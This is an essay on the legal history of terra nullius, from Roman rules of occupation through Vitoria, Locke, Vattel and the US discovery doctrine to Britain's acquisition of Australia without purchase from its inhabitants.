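# Terra nullius and the treatment of inhabited land as unowned

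## What it means for land to belong to no one

Terra nullius is a Latin phrase for land that belongs to no one and is therefore open to whoever first takes possession of it. The idea raises few objections when applied to an uninhabited island, but between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries European powers used the same reasoning to take inhabited land in the Americas, Africa, Australia and elsewhere. Their lawyers and officials held that the inhabitants did not own the land, had no government, or both. The phrase came into legal use only in the late nineteenth century, but the argument has its roots in Roman private law.

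Courts have since rejected terra nullius for inhabited land. In 1975 the International Court of Justice advised that Western Sahara, whose nomadic tribes had chiefs able to represent them, had not been terra nullius when Spain colonised it. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), a majority of the High Court of Australia accepted that Indigenous people could still hold land under their own customs after Britain began governing it. Both decisions depend on what earlier lawyers had meant by an unowned thing and on how owning land differs from governing it.

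### The first-taker rule

The rule for unowned land starts with Roman law on hunting. Under the *Institutes*, a law textbook issued by the emperor Justinian in 533, a wild animal, bird or fish belongs to whoever catches it, because "natural reason gives to the first occupant that which had no previous owner" (English translation from Fordham University's *Book I. Of Persons*). The Latin name for an unowned thing is res nullius, nobody's thing. Becoming its owner by taking possession of it is called occupation.

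A hunter had to capture a wild animal to own it. Wounding it was not enough, because many things could still prevent the capture. If a captured animal escaped and was out of sight or hard to chase, it became unowned again, and the next hunter could take it. A tame animal, however, still belonged to its owner after it strayed. Anyone who kept a neighbour's frightened geese for profit committed theft, however far the geese had flown, so a thing could have an owner who was nowhere near it.

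The *Institutes* already extended the rule to land, but only in the unusual case of an island that rose out of the sea, which went to its first occupant because nobody had owned it before. Islands that formed in a river went to the owners of the banks. Disuse alone did not make land ownerless. A flooded field still belonged to its owner when the water went down, and a ruling in Justinian's Code, translated in the Ames Foundation's *Commentators*, protected the possession of people who had left their fields uncultivated out of fear.

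Under Roman law, the first taker could acquire an ownerless thing only if it was of a kind that the law left open to taking. Temples and city walls belonged to no one, according to the *Institutes*, but a passer-by could not claim them. Accursius, a thirteenth-century jurist whose notes on the Roman texts became the standard ones, counted seven senses in which a thing could be "no one's", in a passage that appears in the Ames Foundation's *Glossators*. The first taker could acquire wild animals, abandoned goods, and treasure so old that nobody remembered its owner (though half of the treasure went to the owner of the ground), but not sacred things, an inheritance that the heir had not yet accepted, a sick slave whose owner had thrown him out, or a free person.

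European writers later extended the idea of occupation beyond hunting. The historian Andrew Fitzmaurice traces this change in *Sovereignty, Property and Empire, 1500–2000*. Medieval authors used occupation to explain how a person could acquire a right in a thing, and they pictured someone taking it by hand. Writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries required use or improvement instead, and many of them placed farming peoples above peoples who did not farm. By the nineteenth century jurists were applying the idea to government itself. The change from taking by hand to using matters for inhabited land because it lets a writer argue that people can live in a place for generations without ever having taken possession of it.

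### Owning land and governing it

Ownership is a private or communal right to land. Sovereignty is the right to govern a territory by making its laws, taxing its people and running its courts. A government normally has sovereignty over thousands of farms that it does not own, and a foreigner who buys one of those farms gains no right to govern it. When a province passes from one state to another, the farmers can keep their fields and pay taxes to the new state.

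In colonial arguments, non-European peoples "were said to have no property or no sovereignty ..." (Fitzmaurice 2014, *Beyond “terra nullius”*). If newcomers denied only their sovereignty, these peoples could in principle keep their land under a new ruler. Denying their ownership meant that somebody else could grant the land away.

The definition of terra nullius depends on whether the right in question is property or sovereignty. Benton and Straumann (2010), in *Acquiring Empire by Law*, take it to mean land without owners. They object to reading it as land without sovereignty, a meaning they trace to international law of the late nineteenth century. Fitzmaurice found that arguments from occupation shifted between property and sovereignty, depending on what an empire wanted. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought that only property could be acquired by occupation, while Hugo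 Grotius before him and Jean-Jacques Rousseau after him thought that sovereignty could be too.

The main issue in Mabo was whether sovereignty over land brought ownership of it. Queensland argued that when the British Crown became sovereign over the Murray Islands, it also became the owner of all the land in them. Justice Gerard Brennan disagreed. In his summary of the law (Brennan, 1992, *Justice Brennan*), he held that the Crown acquired sovereignty and a radical title, an underlying title that allows it to grant land, and that the islanders' own title survived both. In a passage that the legal scholar Nettheim reproduces, he reasoned that the Crown could count as owner of everything only if nobody else was there. Once a court gives up that assumption, he wrote, "the notion that sovereignty carried ownership in its wake must be rejected too".

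### Taking land and receiving it

Lawyers call a title original when it begins with the present holder, as in occupation, and derivative when it comes from an earlier holder, as in a sale, gift or treaty. In an extract from the Online Library of Liberty, the second-century jurist Gaius describes both receiving a thing from its owner and taking a thing nobody owned as natural ways of acquiring it.

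A derivative title is only as good as the title it comes from. Benton and Straumann cite the Roman jurist Ulpian's maxim that nobody can transfer more right than he has. A buyer therefore has to care whether the seller owned the land. A first occupant doesn't have to pay anyone, but has to maintain that the land had no earlier owner. The form of a colonial claim therefore reveals something about how the claimant regarded the inhabitants. A settler who claimed a valley by occupation denied that anyone already owned it. Paying a chief for the valley treated him as someone with land to sell, although some buyers may have paid to keep the peace and thought little about title.

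States acquire territory in parallel ways. International law recognised three that matter for colonial history, as Brennan set them out in the High Court of Australia:

- Conquest: a state defeats another ruler and keeps the territory. Modern international law no longer permits this.
- Cession: a ruler gives up the territory, usually by treaty.
- Occupation: a state takes possession of territory that is terra nullius.

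Cicero gave a similar scheme for private property in the first century BC. In a passage that Benton and Straumann cite, he wrote that nothing is private by nature. Things become private because people long ago moved into empty places, won them in war, or got them by law, bargain or lot.

Cession and conquest presuppose a ruler who signs the land away or loses it, while occupation presupposes that there is no one to take it from. Brennan observed that European states nevertheless applied occupation to inhabited countries if their people did not form a society permanently united for political action. In his account, international law had enlarged terra nullius to include such territory.

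### Blackstone's two classes of colony

English law used its own version of the scheme to decide which laws applied in a new colony. In *Of the Countries Subject to the Laws of England*, part of his *Commentaries* (1765–1769), William Blackstone divided distant colonies into two classes.

In one class of colony, English subjects find land "desert and uncultivated" ("desert" in its old sense of deserted) and settle it from the mother country. English law applies there immediately because the settlers carry it with them as their birthright. They carry only the parts that suit a young colony, such as the general rules of inheritance and protection from personal injury, and not the revenue laws or church courts.

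In the other class, the land is already cultivated and England gains it by conquest or treaty. Its existing laws remain in force until the king changes them. Blackstone made an exception for laws "against the law of God, as in the case of an infidel country", a large exception where the inhabitants were not Christians. He put most of the American colonies in this class. The colonists had got them by treaty or by "driving out the natives", and he declined to discuss whether this accorded with natural justice. Elsewhere in the *Commentaries*, in lines that Brennan quoted, he wrote that settling empty countries kept within the law of nature, but he doubted whether nature, reason or Christianity could justify seizing inhabited ones and driving out or massacring their people.

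Blackstone's two classes of colony do not clearly cover land that is inhabited but uncultivated. He sorted the colonies by whether the land was cultivated, but when he stated which law applied, he wrote of an "uninhabited country". He gave no clear rule for a country of hunters, fishers or herders, and Brennan noted that Blackstone could state no rule by which English law took effect where people already lived.

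Later lawyers treated such a country as if it were empty and classed it as a settled colony, where English law applied from the start because they assumed there was no other law. In an extract on *Justice Brennan And Settled Colonies*, a page of Australia's National Film and Sound Archive, Brennan described their assumption that the inhabitants had no laws and no ruler, and that their society was "primitive". Customary tenure, which is landholding under a community's own and often unwritten rules, depends on those rules having some force. In a conquered or ceded colony the rules continued until the Crown changed them, but in a settled colony an English judge could treat them as if they had never been law.

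### A valley in four conditions

Suppose a newcomer backed by a state arrives in a valley and wants both to farm it and to bring it under his government. What he can claim depends on who is there and how he regards them.

| The valley | Claim to the land | Claim to govern |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody lives there or uses it. | He takes it by occupation. | His state gains sovereignty by occupation. |
| People use it, but he does not count their use as ownership. | He claims it by occupation. By the people's own rules, he is taking their land. | His state claims sovereignty by occupation if it also recognises no ruler there. |
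| People own it, but he recognises no ruler over them. | He has to buy from the owners. | His state claims sovereignty by occupation. The owners should keep their land. |
| People own it and a ruler whom he recognises governs it. | He has to buy from the owners. | His state needs a treaty or a conquest. |

The top and bottom rows raise few difficulties. An empty valley has nobody to object, and where the newcomer recognises both the owners and the ruler, everyone at least agrees on whose consent is missing. Colonial disputes concern the two middle rows, where what the newcomer can claim depends on his own opinion of the inhabitants. He might see fish traps, burnt hillsides and winter camps and conclude that none of it amounts to property. Or he might accept that families own their gardens but find no king and conclude that nobody governs.

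An error of fact or an error of standard can lead a newcomer to claim falsely that the valley is free. In an error of fact, he believes that nobody is there, perhaps because he came in the season when the people were on the coast. Better information corrects this error. In an error of standard, he knows that people are there, but what they do does not meet his test for owning or governing. Learning more about them, even the name of every family in the valley, need not change his mind, because the test stays the same.

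In the valley, the newcomer picks the test for ownership, applies it to people who have never heard of it, and gets the land if they fail. Every property system needs some test, since it would be strange if seeing a mountain were enough to own it. But when the Romans required a hunter to catch a boar before he owned it, all the hunters already lived under that rule. The Roman texts also do not obviously support a test of constant cultivation, given what they say about flooded and neglected fields.

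Shared land is especially exposed to this mistake. If the inhabitants tell a newcomer that no single person owns the upper pasture, he may take them to mean that anyone can have it. The *Institutes* distinguished things open to everyone from things shared by a particular community. Air and sea are common to all mankind, and anybody may put up a hut or dry nets on the shore. Theatres and race-courses belong in common to a whole city, but that does not entitle a foreigner to take one. A pasture that forty families share is more like the theatre. The families can have rules about who grazes what and when, and they can keep strangers out. The terms have long been used inconsistently. One medieval note in the Ames Foundation collection remarks that the Roman texts describe the same things as "no one's" in one place and "common" in another.

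### Legible title

A newcomer to an inhabited valley can see the people who live there, but an official in a distant capital often has only a register to go by. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott argued that early modern governments knew very little about who their subjects were, what land they held and what it yielded. To tax and conscript them, officials introduced permanent surnames, uniform measures and the cadastral map, a survey that ties each parcel of land to a person who owes tax on it. They wanted a society that an outsider could understand from a desk, a goal Scott called legibility.

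Customary tenure is hard to record in a land register. Scott imagined a village where families have the use of particular plots during the main growing season, the village redistributes the plots every seven years, and all the cropland becomes common grazing after the harvest. Each villager knows exactly what he may do and when, but a clerk whose form has one line for each parcel and one space for the owner's name cannot write it down. He can enter the headman, whoever is farming the plot that year, or nobody, and all three entries are wrong. Scott added that once courts and tax collectors rely on the register, the person it names can act as the owner, and neighbours with older claims have no record of them.

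Scott was writing mainly about administration and planning, and only partly about colonies, but his point also applies to unowned land. A claim has legible title when a record of it exists in a form that the official, court or machine making the decision can read. The valley's inhabitants may have a good claim by their own rules but no legible title, in which case their valley looks the same in the register as an empty one. An official might infer from the blank that nobody lives there, which is an error of fact, or might know about the inhabitants but hold that only an entry in the register counts, which is an error of standard.

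## Arguments over American land, 1530s to 1830s

Spain conquered Mexico and much of Peru before its scholars had agreed on what right it had to be there. The crown relied mainly on a 1493 grant from Pope Alexander VI, which gave Castile the lands that Columbus had found or might still find, provided no other Christian prince held them. Pagden notes in *Defending Empire* that a royal law code still cited the grant in 1680. Lawyers could also appeal to the Roman rule that an unowned thing belongs to the first person to take it. In the 1530s, theologians at the University of Salamanca applied that rule to America and concluded that it gave Spain no title, because the land already had owners.

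### Why discovery gave Spain nothing

In *The First Relectio*, a lecture at Salamanca in January 1539, Francisco de Vitoria asked whether the inhabitants of America had been true owners before the Spaniards came, both in private law (whether people owned their goods) and in public law (whether their princes were real princes). He argued that because the inhabitants had been in peaceable possession, Spain, or anyone else who wanted to disturb them, had to prove that they were not owners. The only possible grounds he could think of were that they were sinners, that they were unbelievers, or that they lacked reason.

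He spent most of the first part of the lecture on sin and unbelief, and concluded that neither stops a person from owning things. The Church had already condemned the view that a person in mortal sin can own nothing, and Christians accepted that Muslims and Jews owned their property.

Vitoria then considered whether ownership requires reason. He argued that ownership is a right, and that only a being that can be wronged can have rights. Someone who keeps a wolf from its prey does not wrong the wolf, so a wolf owns nothing. A small child can be wronged, and can therefore own things before he is able to reason. Vitoria thought this probably held for adults of unsound mind as well, but his case did not depend on it, because the people of America had ordered communities, marriage, magistrates, laws, workshops and trade, all of which require reason.

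Vitoria's imagined opponent also argued from slavery. Aristotle had written that some people are slaves by nature, and a passage of Roman law allowed anyone to take possession of a slave whose master had abandoned him. If the inhabitants were natural slaves without masters, they would themselves be res nullius, or unowned property, and the Spaniards could take them. Vitoria answered that Aristotle meant only that some people need others to govern them, and not that anyone could seize their property or sell them.

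Vitoria then rejected the claim by discovery in a single paragraph. The law grants unowned things to their first occupant, but the land in America already had owners, so discovery by itself gave Spain no more right to seize it than "if it had been they who had discovered us". He noted that Columbus had first set sail relying on this title alone.

Vitoria also rejected claims that did not depend on the land being unowned. He argued that even if the Emperor were lord of the whole world, he would have only jurisdiction over it, and could not hand out towns and estates as if he owned them. Spain also could not rely on the inhabitants' acceptance of its king, because fear and ignorance invalidate a choice, and they had accepted him in front of armed men without understanding what the Spaniards wanted. This objection would also apply to many of the land sales and treaties that colonists later obtained.

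Vitoria's colleague Domingo de Soto had reached similar conclusions a few years earlier. In a lecture of 1535 (Pagden dates it to 1534), he admitted that he did not see what right Spain had to take the inhabitants' goods or subject them to its rule. Koskenniemi quotes the original Latin in *Empire and International Law* (2011). Soto also thought that a universal ruler would need the consent of most of mankind, which no assembly had ever met to give. Nor could the Roman emperors have passed on a claim to America, since nobody there had heard of them. According to Cambridge University Library's *Domingo de Soto (1494–1560)*, he denounced the conquistadors' greed and denied that the right to preach the Gospel excused it.

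### The lawful titles

In the last part of the lecture, Vitoria listed ways in which Spain could have acquired lawful power over the inhabitants, and he did not conclude that it had to leave. He started with a right of all peoples to travel and trade. If the inhabitants let other foreigners dig for gold or fish for pearls, they had to let Spaniards do so too. The rule that unowned things belong to the first taker did not give Spain the land, but it let Spaniards keep gold in the ground and pearls in the sea that nobody had appropriated, just as it let them keep fish.

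Vitoria held that inhabitants who refused these rights wronged the Spaniards, who could then respond with war. He required the Spaniards to try persuasion first, and he allowed that people might reasonably fear armed strangers. But if moderate measures failed, Spain could seize cities, take property and depose rulers. His argument assumed that the visitors did no harm, although he said he had heard of massacres and plunder. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf later objected that hosts were entitled to ask how many visitors were coming and why.

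Koskenniemi argues that the Salamanca theologians' work on property, contract and exchange mattered most in the long run, because treating these as universal rights gave Europeans a way to dominate other peoples without annexing them.

Vitoria also suggested tentatively that Spain might govern the inhabitants for their own good if they proved unable to govern themselves. The theologian Melchor Cano replied in 1546 that helping people is an act of charity, and nobody can perform charity by force. According to Pagden, Cano compared the crown to a beggar, who may be due alms but has no power to extract them.

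### Land with too few people

The English could not use the papal grant, and Elizabeth I rejected it. In 1580 she told Spain that popes had no right to give the world to princes, and that putting up monuments and naming rivers did not create property. Her argument helped against Spain, but the English still needed a title of their own. Fitzmaurice recounts that in 1607, the year the Virginia Company founded its colony on the Chesapeake, its members considered whether to justify the venture and decided that silence was prudent.

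Others extended the idea of empty land to cover land with few people. Walter Raleigh, who had sponsored earlier attempts to settle Virginia, asked why occupation should give good title in an uninhabited country but not in a thinly inhabited one. He also asked whether a single family should hold a whole southern continent because it had settled at one end. The poet John Donne, by then dean of St Paul's, made the same argument in a sermon to the Virginia Company in 1622. He said that a man no more becomes lord of a continent by having a few cottages at its edge than he comes to own the sea by having two or three boats on it.

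Raleigh and Donne's argument is reasonable in extreme cases, since one family at the Strait of Magellan would have a poor claim to Australia. But Virginia had thousands of inhabitants in many villages, and neither man said how many people it took to fill a country or who should count them.

### Locke's acre

John Locke offered a way to decide how much land a person owns. He knew colonial business well, having served as secretary to the proprietors of Carolina. In 1689 Locke, in *Second Treatise*, began with the premise that God gave the earth to mankind in common. He then had to explain how anyone could own a piece of it without asking everyone else. His argument runs as follows:

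1. Every man owns his own person, and therefore his labour.
2. When he takes something out of its natural state, he mixes his labour with it and makes it his. Locke asked when acorns become the property of the man who eats them, and answered that it must be when he picks them up. If gathering them did not make them his, nothing later could.
3. He does not need the consent of mankind, because he would starve while waiting for it.
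4. He must leave enough, and as good, for others, and he must not take more than he can use before it spoils.
5. He acquires land in the same way. He owns as much as he tills, plants, improves and can use the product of.

Under Locke's rules, a Native American hunter owns the deer he kills but not the forest where he hunts. Locke described him as a man "who knows no enclosure, and is still a tenant in common". He shares the forest with everyone else, including English settlers who want to plough it.

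Locke then tried to show how much farming adds to the value of land. He compared an acre in England that bears twenty bushels of wheat with an acre in America that would bear the same with the same husbandry. He held that the two had the same natural value, but he put the yearly benefit from the English acre at five pounds and thought that everything an Indian got from the American one might not fetch a penny if sold in England. Five pounds was 1,200 pence, but Locke claimed only that the American acre yielded less than a thousandth as much. Elsewhere he gave a more cautious estimate, that enclosed land produces ten times as much as equally good land lying in common, though he said a hundred times was nearer the truth. On the lower figure, he argued, a man who encloses ten acres can live as well as he would from a hundred wild ones, and so gives ninety acres back to mankind.

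The comparison is flawed because Locke priced the American acre by what its products would sell for in England. The people who lived on that land ate the meat, wore the skins and burned the wood, and sold little of it in England. Even if his figures were right, they would show only that a farmer could afford to pay the hunters for their land, not that he owed them nothing. And a farmer who ploughs the woods where they find deer has hardly left them "enough, and as good".

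Locke also recognised a kind of common land that no stranger could enclose. He wrote that an English village common is the joint property of a parish under the law of the country, and that nobody may take any of it without the other commoners' consent. Native communities also had rules about who could hunt, fish and plant where. Locke's argument applies to their land only if those rules did not count as law, which he assumed without argument.

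### Vattel on hunters and herders

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel applied the argument to whole nations in *The Law of Nations* (1758), a handbook that statesmen and judges used for more than a century. In section 81 of its first book, he wrote that every nation has a duty to cultivate its land, because the earth could not otherwise feed mankind. He argued that peoples who live by hunting or herding take up more land than they would need if they farmed it, so they cannot complain if more industrious nations that are short of room at home come and take part of it.

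Vattel called the conquest of Peru and Mexico a notorious usurpation because they were civilised empires. He argued that colonies in North America could be lawful if they kept within just bounds, because the people there "rather ranged through than inhabited" their country.

Vattel returned to the question in section 209, where he said that a nation could settle part of a vast country that contained only small wandering peoples. He argued that their unsettled way of living there was not true and legal possession, and that Europeans could take land these peoples did not particularly need and did not constantly use. He then praised the Puritans of New England, who had bought their land from the Indians although they already held a royal charter, and William Penn, who did the same in Pennsylvania. Vattel treated these purchases as generosity, whereas by Vitoria's reasoning the buyers were paying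 the land's owners.

Vattel took a different view of herders in Book II of *The Law of Nations*. He wrote that wandering families of shepherds possess their country in common and that other nations may not deprive them of it. The Arabs, he argued, use their land in their own way and need not accept anyone else's laws about it. Another people could settle among them only if it had an absolute need for land, and even in North America the settlers had to leave enough for the natives.

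A lawyer for a colony can therefore quote Vattel on ranging and inhabiting, while a lawyer for a nomadic people can quote him on the Arabs. His argument as a whole allowed crowded nations to take some of the land in a thinly used country, under certain conditions. He did not say how crowded they had to be or how much land they had to leave for the inhabitants, so in practice the settlers decided both.

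### Cornfields, deer parks and consent

Much of eastern North America did not fit Vattel's description. From Florida to the St Lawrence, many peoples grew maize, beans and squash, and in most of these societies women did the farming. The first colonists at Jamestown ate corn they bought or seized from the people around them. The Plymouth colonists settled in 1620 among the cleared fields of Patuxet, a village whose inhabitants had died in an epidemic. Farmers moved their plots when the soil lost its fertility, so a field that looked abandoned might be lying fallow. By Locke's own test, the people who planted these fields owned them, so his argument could apply only to the woods and hunting grounds in between.

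Roger Williams, a minister in Massachusetts in the 1630s, compared the Indians' hunting grounds to land in England. English noblemen kept great parks and the king kept great forests only for their game, and nobody was free to invade them. The Indians hunted over their woods and burned the undergrowth to improve them, so Williams argued that their claim was no worse. His opponent John Cotton replied that burning millions of acres for pastime gave no just title to a continent. Cotton was treating a livelihood as a sport, and he did not explain why the English could own parks kept only for game. Large parts of the Scottish Highlands also had few people and little ploughland, but no English writer concluded that foreigners could land there and claim them.

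In *On the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), Pufendorf rejected the idea that labour alone creates property. He argued that one person's taking or working a thing does not oblige everyone else to keep away from it unless they have agreed to this, at least tacitly. He added that when a people takes a region as a whole, the parts that no individual has claimed belong to that people and not to the next comer. On this view, uncultivated land in an inhabited country still belongs to the people who live there.

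The German philosopher Christian Wolff, whose work Vattel set out to popularise, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In 1749 he wrote that families who wander through uncultivated country have occupied it without farming it, because their regular movements show that they intend to keep using it.

These objections do not rule out a more modest claim, that people with far more land than they can use may have some duty towards people with none. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had accepted this in 1625. He thought strangers could settle waste land in another people's country if they lived under that people's government. English colonists did not meet this condition, because they brought their own government.

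### Purchase and the Proclamation of 1763

Colonists often bought land even though they had arguments for taking it without payment. Dutch policy in North America was to buy land from the inhabitants, and many English settlers also bought it. Buying was usually cheaper than fighting, and a deed helped defend a claim against a rival colony or a neighbour. But some buyers dealt with people who had no authority to sell, or used drink and threats. Some sellers probably thought they were agreeing to share the land, since their own rules did not include permanent sale to a stranger.

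After Britain won the Seven Years' War, frauds of this kind threatened to start another war on the frontier. George III responded with the Royal Proclamation of 1763, which reserved the country west of the Appalachian watershed to the Indians "as their Hunting Grounds", forbade settlement there, and banned private purchases of Indian land. An Indian nation could sell its land only to the Crown, at a public meeting.

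The king thus recognised a claim to the kind of land that Locke and Vattel had treated as open. He also called the territory part of his dominions, so he protected the inhabitants' possession while claiming sovereignty over them. Settlers and speculators widely ignored the ban, but it remains important in Canadian law. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada held that terra nullius had never applied there.

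### The discovery doctrine

The ban on private purchase led to the main American case, *Johnson v M'Intosh*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1823. Speculators had bought large tracts from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775, and heirs to those purchases later claimed land that William M'Intosh had bought from the United States. No Indian nation was a party to the case, and the historians Stuart Banner and Eric Kades have argued that the two sides colluded to obtain a ruling.

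M'Intosh's lawyers argued, as Locke had, that the tribes had not used the land in a way that could stop farmers from appropriating it. Chief Justice John Marshall declined to decide whether farmers have a right, on abstract principles, to expel hunters. He based his ruling on what he took to be the practice of European governments. Under that practice, the nation that discovered a country gained title to it against other European nations, with the sole right to acquire the land from its inhabitants. The inhabitants kept a right of occupancy, meaning they could lawfully stay on the land and use it as they wished, but they could sell it only to the discovering government. A private buyer therefore got nothing that an American court would enforce.

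The discovery doctrine is easy to confuse with terra nullius because both can start with explorers landing and claiming territory for their country. If land is terra nullius, nobody has a claim to it that the newcomer must deal with. Under the discovery doctrine, the inhabitants have a legal claim, which the government must obtain by purchase or conquest before a settler can hold the land free of it. The doctrine was still very bad for the inhabitants. Only the government could lawfully buy their land, so no other buyer could bid up the price, and Marshall counted conquest as well as purchase among the ways to end their occupancy. He conceded that it was extravagant to treat the discovery of an inhabited country as conquest, but held that "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny".

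The doctrine's origins are disputed. In *Doctrines of Discovery*, Lind (2020) describes how Felix Cohen, a pioneer of federal Indian law in the 1940s, traced it to a natural right of discovery in Vitoria. Vitoria accepted such a right for land without owners but denied that it applied to America. The legal scholar Kent McNeil has called Marshall's authority for the doctrine flimsy and doubts that European law ever contained such a rule. Blake Watson points to evidence, which Marshall passed over, that some Dutch and English settlers treated the Indians as full owners.

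Marshall soon narrowed the effect of discovery in *Worcester v Georgia* (1832). Georgia had imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living in Cherokee country without a state licence, and Marshall held that the state's laws had no force there. He now found it hard to see how discovery could cancel the rights of people who already possessed a country, a position close to Vitoria's. In his view, discovery settled only which European nation could buy the land, and a royal charter conveyed only the exclusive right to purchase "such lands as the natives were willing to sell". He cited Vattel for the rule that a weak state does not lose its independence by accepting a stronger one's protection.

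The *Worcester* ruling did the Cherokee little good. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the following year, and in 1838 the army drove most of the Cherokee from their land, on a journey that killed thousands. Within ten years of the ruling, the Supreme Court returned in five cases to the rule that discovery gave the government ultimate title, subject to the Indians' occupancy.

Campaigners for Indigenous rights have long blamed the doctrine of discovery on the papal grants of the fifteenth century. In March 2023 two Vatican departments repudiated the doctrine in a joint statement, saying that it had never been part of Catholic teaching and that the grants had failed to reflect the equal dignity and rights of Indigenous peoples. The statement did not formally annul the grants, and it put much of the blame on colonial powers that had used them for political ends. It also had no effect on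 property law. American courts take the doctrine from Marshall, and the Supreme Court cited it in 2005 when refusing to exempt the Oneida Nation from city taxes on ancestral land it had bought back.

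## How Britain took Australia without buying it, 1768 to 1889

By the middle of the eighteenth century, British governments generally expected to buy land from the people who lived on it. The Proclamation of 1763 made purchase official policy in North America, and in 1840 Britain signed a treaty in New Zealand that recognised the Maori as owners of their land. In Australia, where British settlement began in 1788, the government bought no land from the inhabitants. The legal historian Stuart Banner traces this departure to what a few British travellers thought they had seen in 1770. He argues that the policy survived decades of protest, some of it from ministers and governors, because so many people held land from the Crown by the time the government learned that the travellers were wrong.

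### Consent, and an island in the Gambia

In 1768 the Royal Society sent James Cook to the Pacific to observe Venus crossing the sun. Written advice to Cook from the society's president, James Douglas, appears in the National Library of Australia's *Hints offered to the consideration of Captain Cook*. Douglas called the people Cook would meet the legal possessors of their countries and wrote that no European nation could settle there without their voluntary consent. He added that conquest could give no just title either, because the inhabitants could never be the aggressors.

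The government, which was paying for the voyage, added secret instructions to look for a southern continent afterwards. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *The search for terra australis*, Cook was to take possession of convenient places "with the consent of the natives". If he found the country uninhabited, he was to put up marks and inscriptions as its first discoverer. But in 1770 he claimed the whole east coast of Australia north of 38° south for George III, although he had met people at several places along it and had nobody's consent.

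The government still expected to pay for land in the 1780s, when it was looking for a place to send convicts. Its first choice was Lemane, an island 400 miles up the Gambia River. Its agent, Richard Bradley, persuaded a local chief to sell the island for £7 10s a year. The principal men of the country then disputed the chief's right to sell it, and Bradley had to give them goods worth £375, equal to fifty years' payments, to satisfy them. The government reimbursed him, treating the dispute as an added cost of the purchase rather than as evidence that nobody owned the island.

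Fear of disease ended the Lemane plan. The committee choosing the site turned to Das Voltas Bay, in what is now Namibia, partly because it thought the inhabitants would probably give up land for an agreed rent. The government rejected that site too and chose Botany Bay, where it made no plan to pay the inhabitants for land.

### What Cook and Banks reported

Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks, who sailed with him, had reported that Aboriginal Australians were few, did not farm, would not fight and did not want to trade. Each of these reports removed a reason for Britain to buy their land.

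After a week at Botany Bay, Cook thought that the people were not numerous and lived in small parties along the water. Banks described a country larger than Europe and "thinly inhabited even to admiration", while admitting that he had never been inland and knew little even of the coast. The people on the coast lived on fish, and the wild produce of the land seemed barely able to support them without it. Since nobody inland could get sea fish, he concluded that the interior was probably "totally uninhabited".

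Banks's reasoning about wild produce was weak because he was judging a continent's food supply from the shore and could count only what he recognised as food. People in the interior lived on seeds, roots, game and river fish. But his guess seemed to answer Raleigh's old question about how many people it takes to fill a country, because an almost empty continent would have plenty of unclaimed land. A small population could also have been an argument for buying, since land with few claimants should be cheap, and colonists in North America had bought enormous tracts with few people on them.

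Cook's report that the people "know nothing of Cultivation" mattered because educated Britons associated property in land with farming. Adam Smith and others taught that societies passed through four stages, from hunting to herding, farming and commerce, and that people began to own land when they began to farm it. Vattel had drawn the legal conclusion in a book available in English from 1760. On this view, buying the land made no sense because hunters had none to sell. The lack of crops supported British claims because Banks took it as evidence that the interior was empty, and others took it as proof that the people on the coast owned nothing.

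Cook also called the inhabitants "a timorous and inoffensive race", although two men with spears had opposed his landing at Botany Bay until he fired on them. When the committee asked Banks whether the inhabitants could prevent 500 men from settling, he answered "Certainly not", and predicted that they would soon abandon the country to the newcomers. In the United States, Henry Knox, the first Secretary of War, advised Congress to buy out Indian claims for a small sum because fighting over them might cause much bloodshed and cost far more money. Because Banks expected so little resistance in Australia, the same calculation favoured paying nothing there.

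The people Cook met had left his presents untouched in their huts. Banks concluded that Britain could not buy land from them, because "there was nothing we could offer that they would take". If he was right, Britain needed to get their agreement another way or stay away, but the government drew neither conclusion.

Only the reports about population and farming bear on whether anyone owned the land. Weakness and indifference to trade goods help explain why Britain could avoid paying, but they don't show whether it owed anything. Of the four, the forecast about resistance may have mattered most. Banner points out that although nomadic peoples on the Great Plains did not farm either, the United States began buying their land soon afterwards, partly out of habit and partly because conquering them would have cost more.

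Some of the people who described the country also had reasons to make it sound empty. James Matra, who had sailed with Cook and proposed a colony there in 1783, listed the "few black inhabitants" among its advantages. Banner suspects some wishful thinking in both the reports and how they were received.

In 1787 Arthur Phillip, the first governor of New South Wales, received instructions to secure his people against attack as soon as he landed and then start cultivating the land. Banner reads this as an order to seize the land by force, though the wording is milder. Phillip also had orders to win the inhabitants' goodwill, but none to ask for their consent or buy land from them. He had the force to take land without doing either, because the first settlers in New South Wales were convicts under armed guard. In much of North America and in New Zealand, the first settlers came in small groups,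 often beyond the reach of their government, and had to buy land because they were too weak to take it.

### What the colonists found

Phillip wrote home within six months of landing that there were far more natives than people in Britain had supposed. Banner gives the continent's population in 1788 as 1 to 1.5 million, though others have put it well below that. Explorers soon found that people lived in the interior too.

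In 1788 the naval captain John Hunter also worked out why the country could look unowned. He wrote that each tribe had a fixed territory and was named after it, but its families spread out by different routes to look for food, so a visitor might find hardly anyone there. The families could gather quickly if they had a dispute with their neighbours.

David Collins, the colony's first judge, found that individuals owned land as well. A man named Bennelong told him repeatedly that the island of Me-mel, close to Sydney Cove, had been his father's and was now his, and that he meant to leave it to a friend. Bennelong also named others who had inherited property of this kind and kept it undisturbed. "Strange as it may seem," Collins wrote, "they have also their real estates." In the same book, without resolving the contradiction, he described the people around Sydney as living in a state of nature,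 a condition in which, according to European theory, nobody could own land.

Later observers in other parts of the continent reported much the same. In Western Australia in the 1830s, the lawyer George Fletcher Moore traced how one piece of country passed from a man named Midgegoroo to his son, and then to three boys of the next generation. George Fife Angas, one of the founders of South Australia, told a House of Commons committee in 1841 that every tribe there had a defined district and that the families within each tribe had their own. Trespassers risked death. When asked, Angas said the colony had "most unquestionably" sold land that Aboriginal people were actually occupying.

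Some officials had doubts. In 1800 the Duke of Portland, the minister responsible for the colony, ordered a survey of unvisited parts of the coast. He told the captain to take possession of useful places "with the consent of the inhabitants, if any", as Cook's instructions had required. Governor Philip Gidley King granted land to other people throughout his years in office, but he told his successor in 1807 that he had always considered Aboriginal people "the real Proprietors of the Soil".

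Banks was wrong about the facts, and the colonists knew it within a year of landing. The policy stayed the same because it had come to depend on a rule that people who hunted and gathered could not own land, however many of them there were. Settlers complained that Aboriginal people who ate corn growing on their former land did not understand the law of property.

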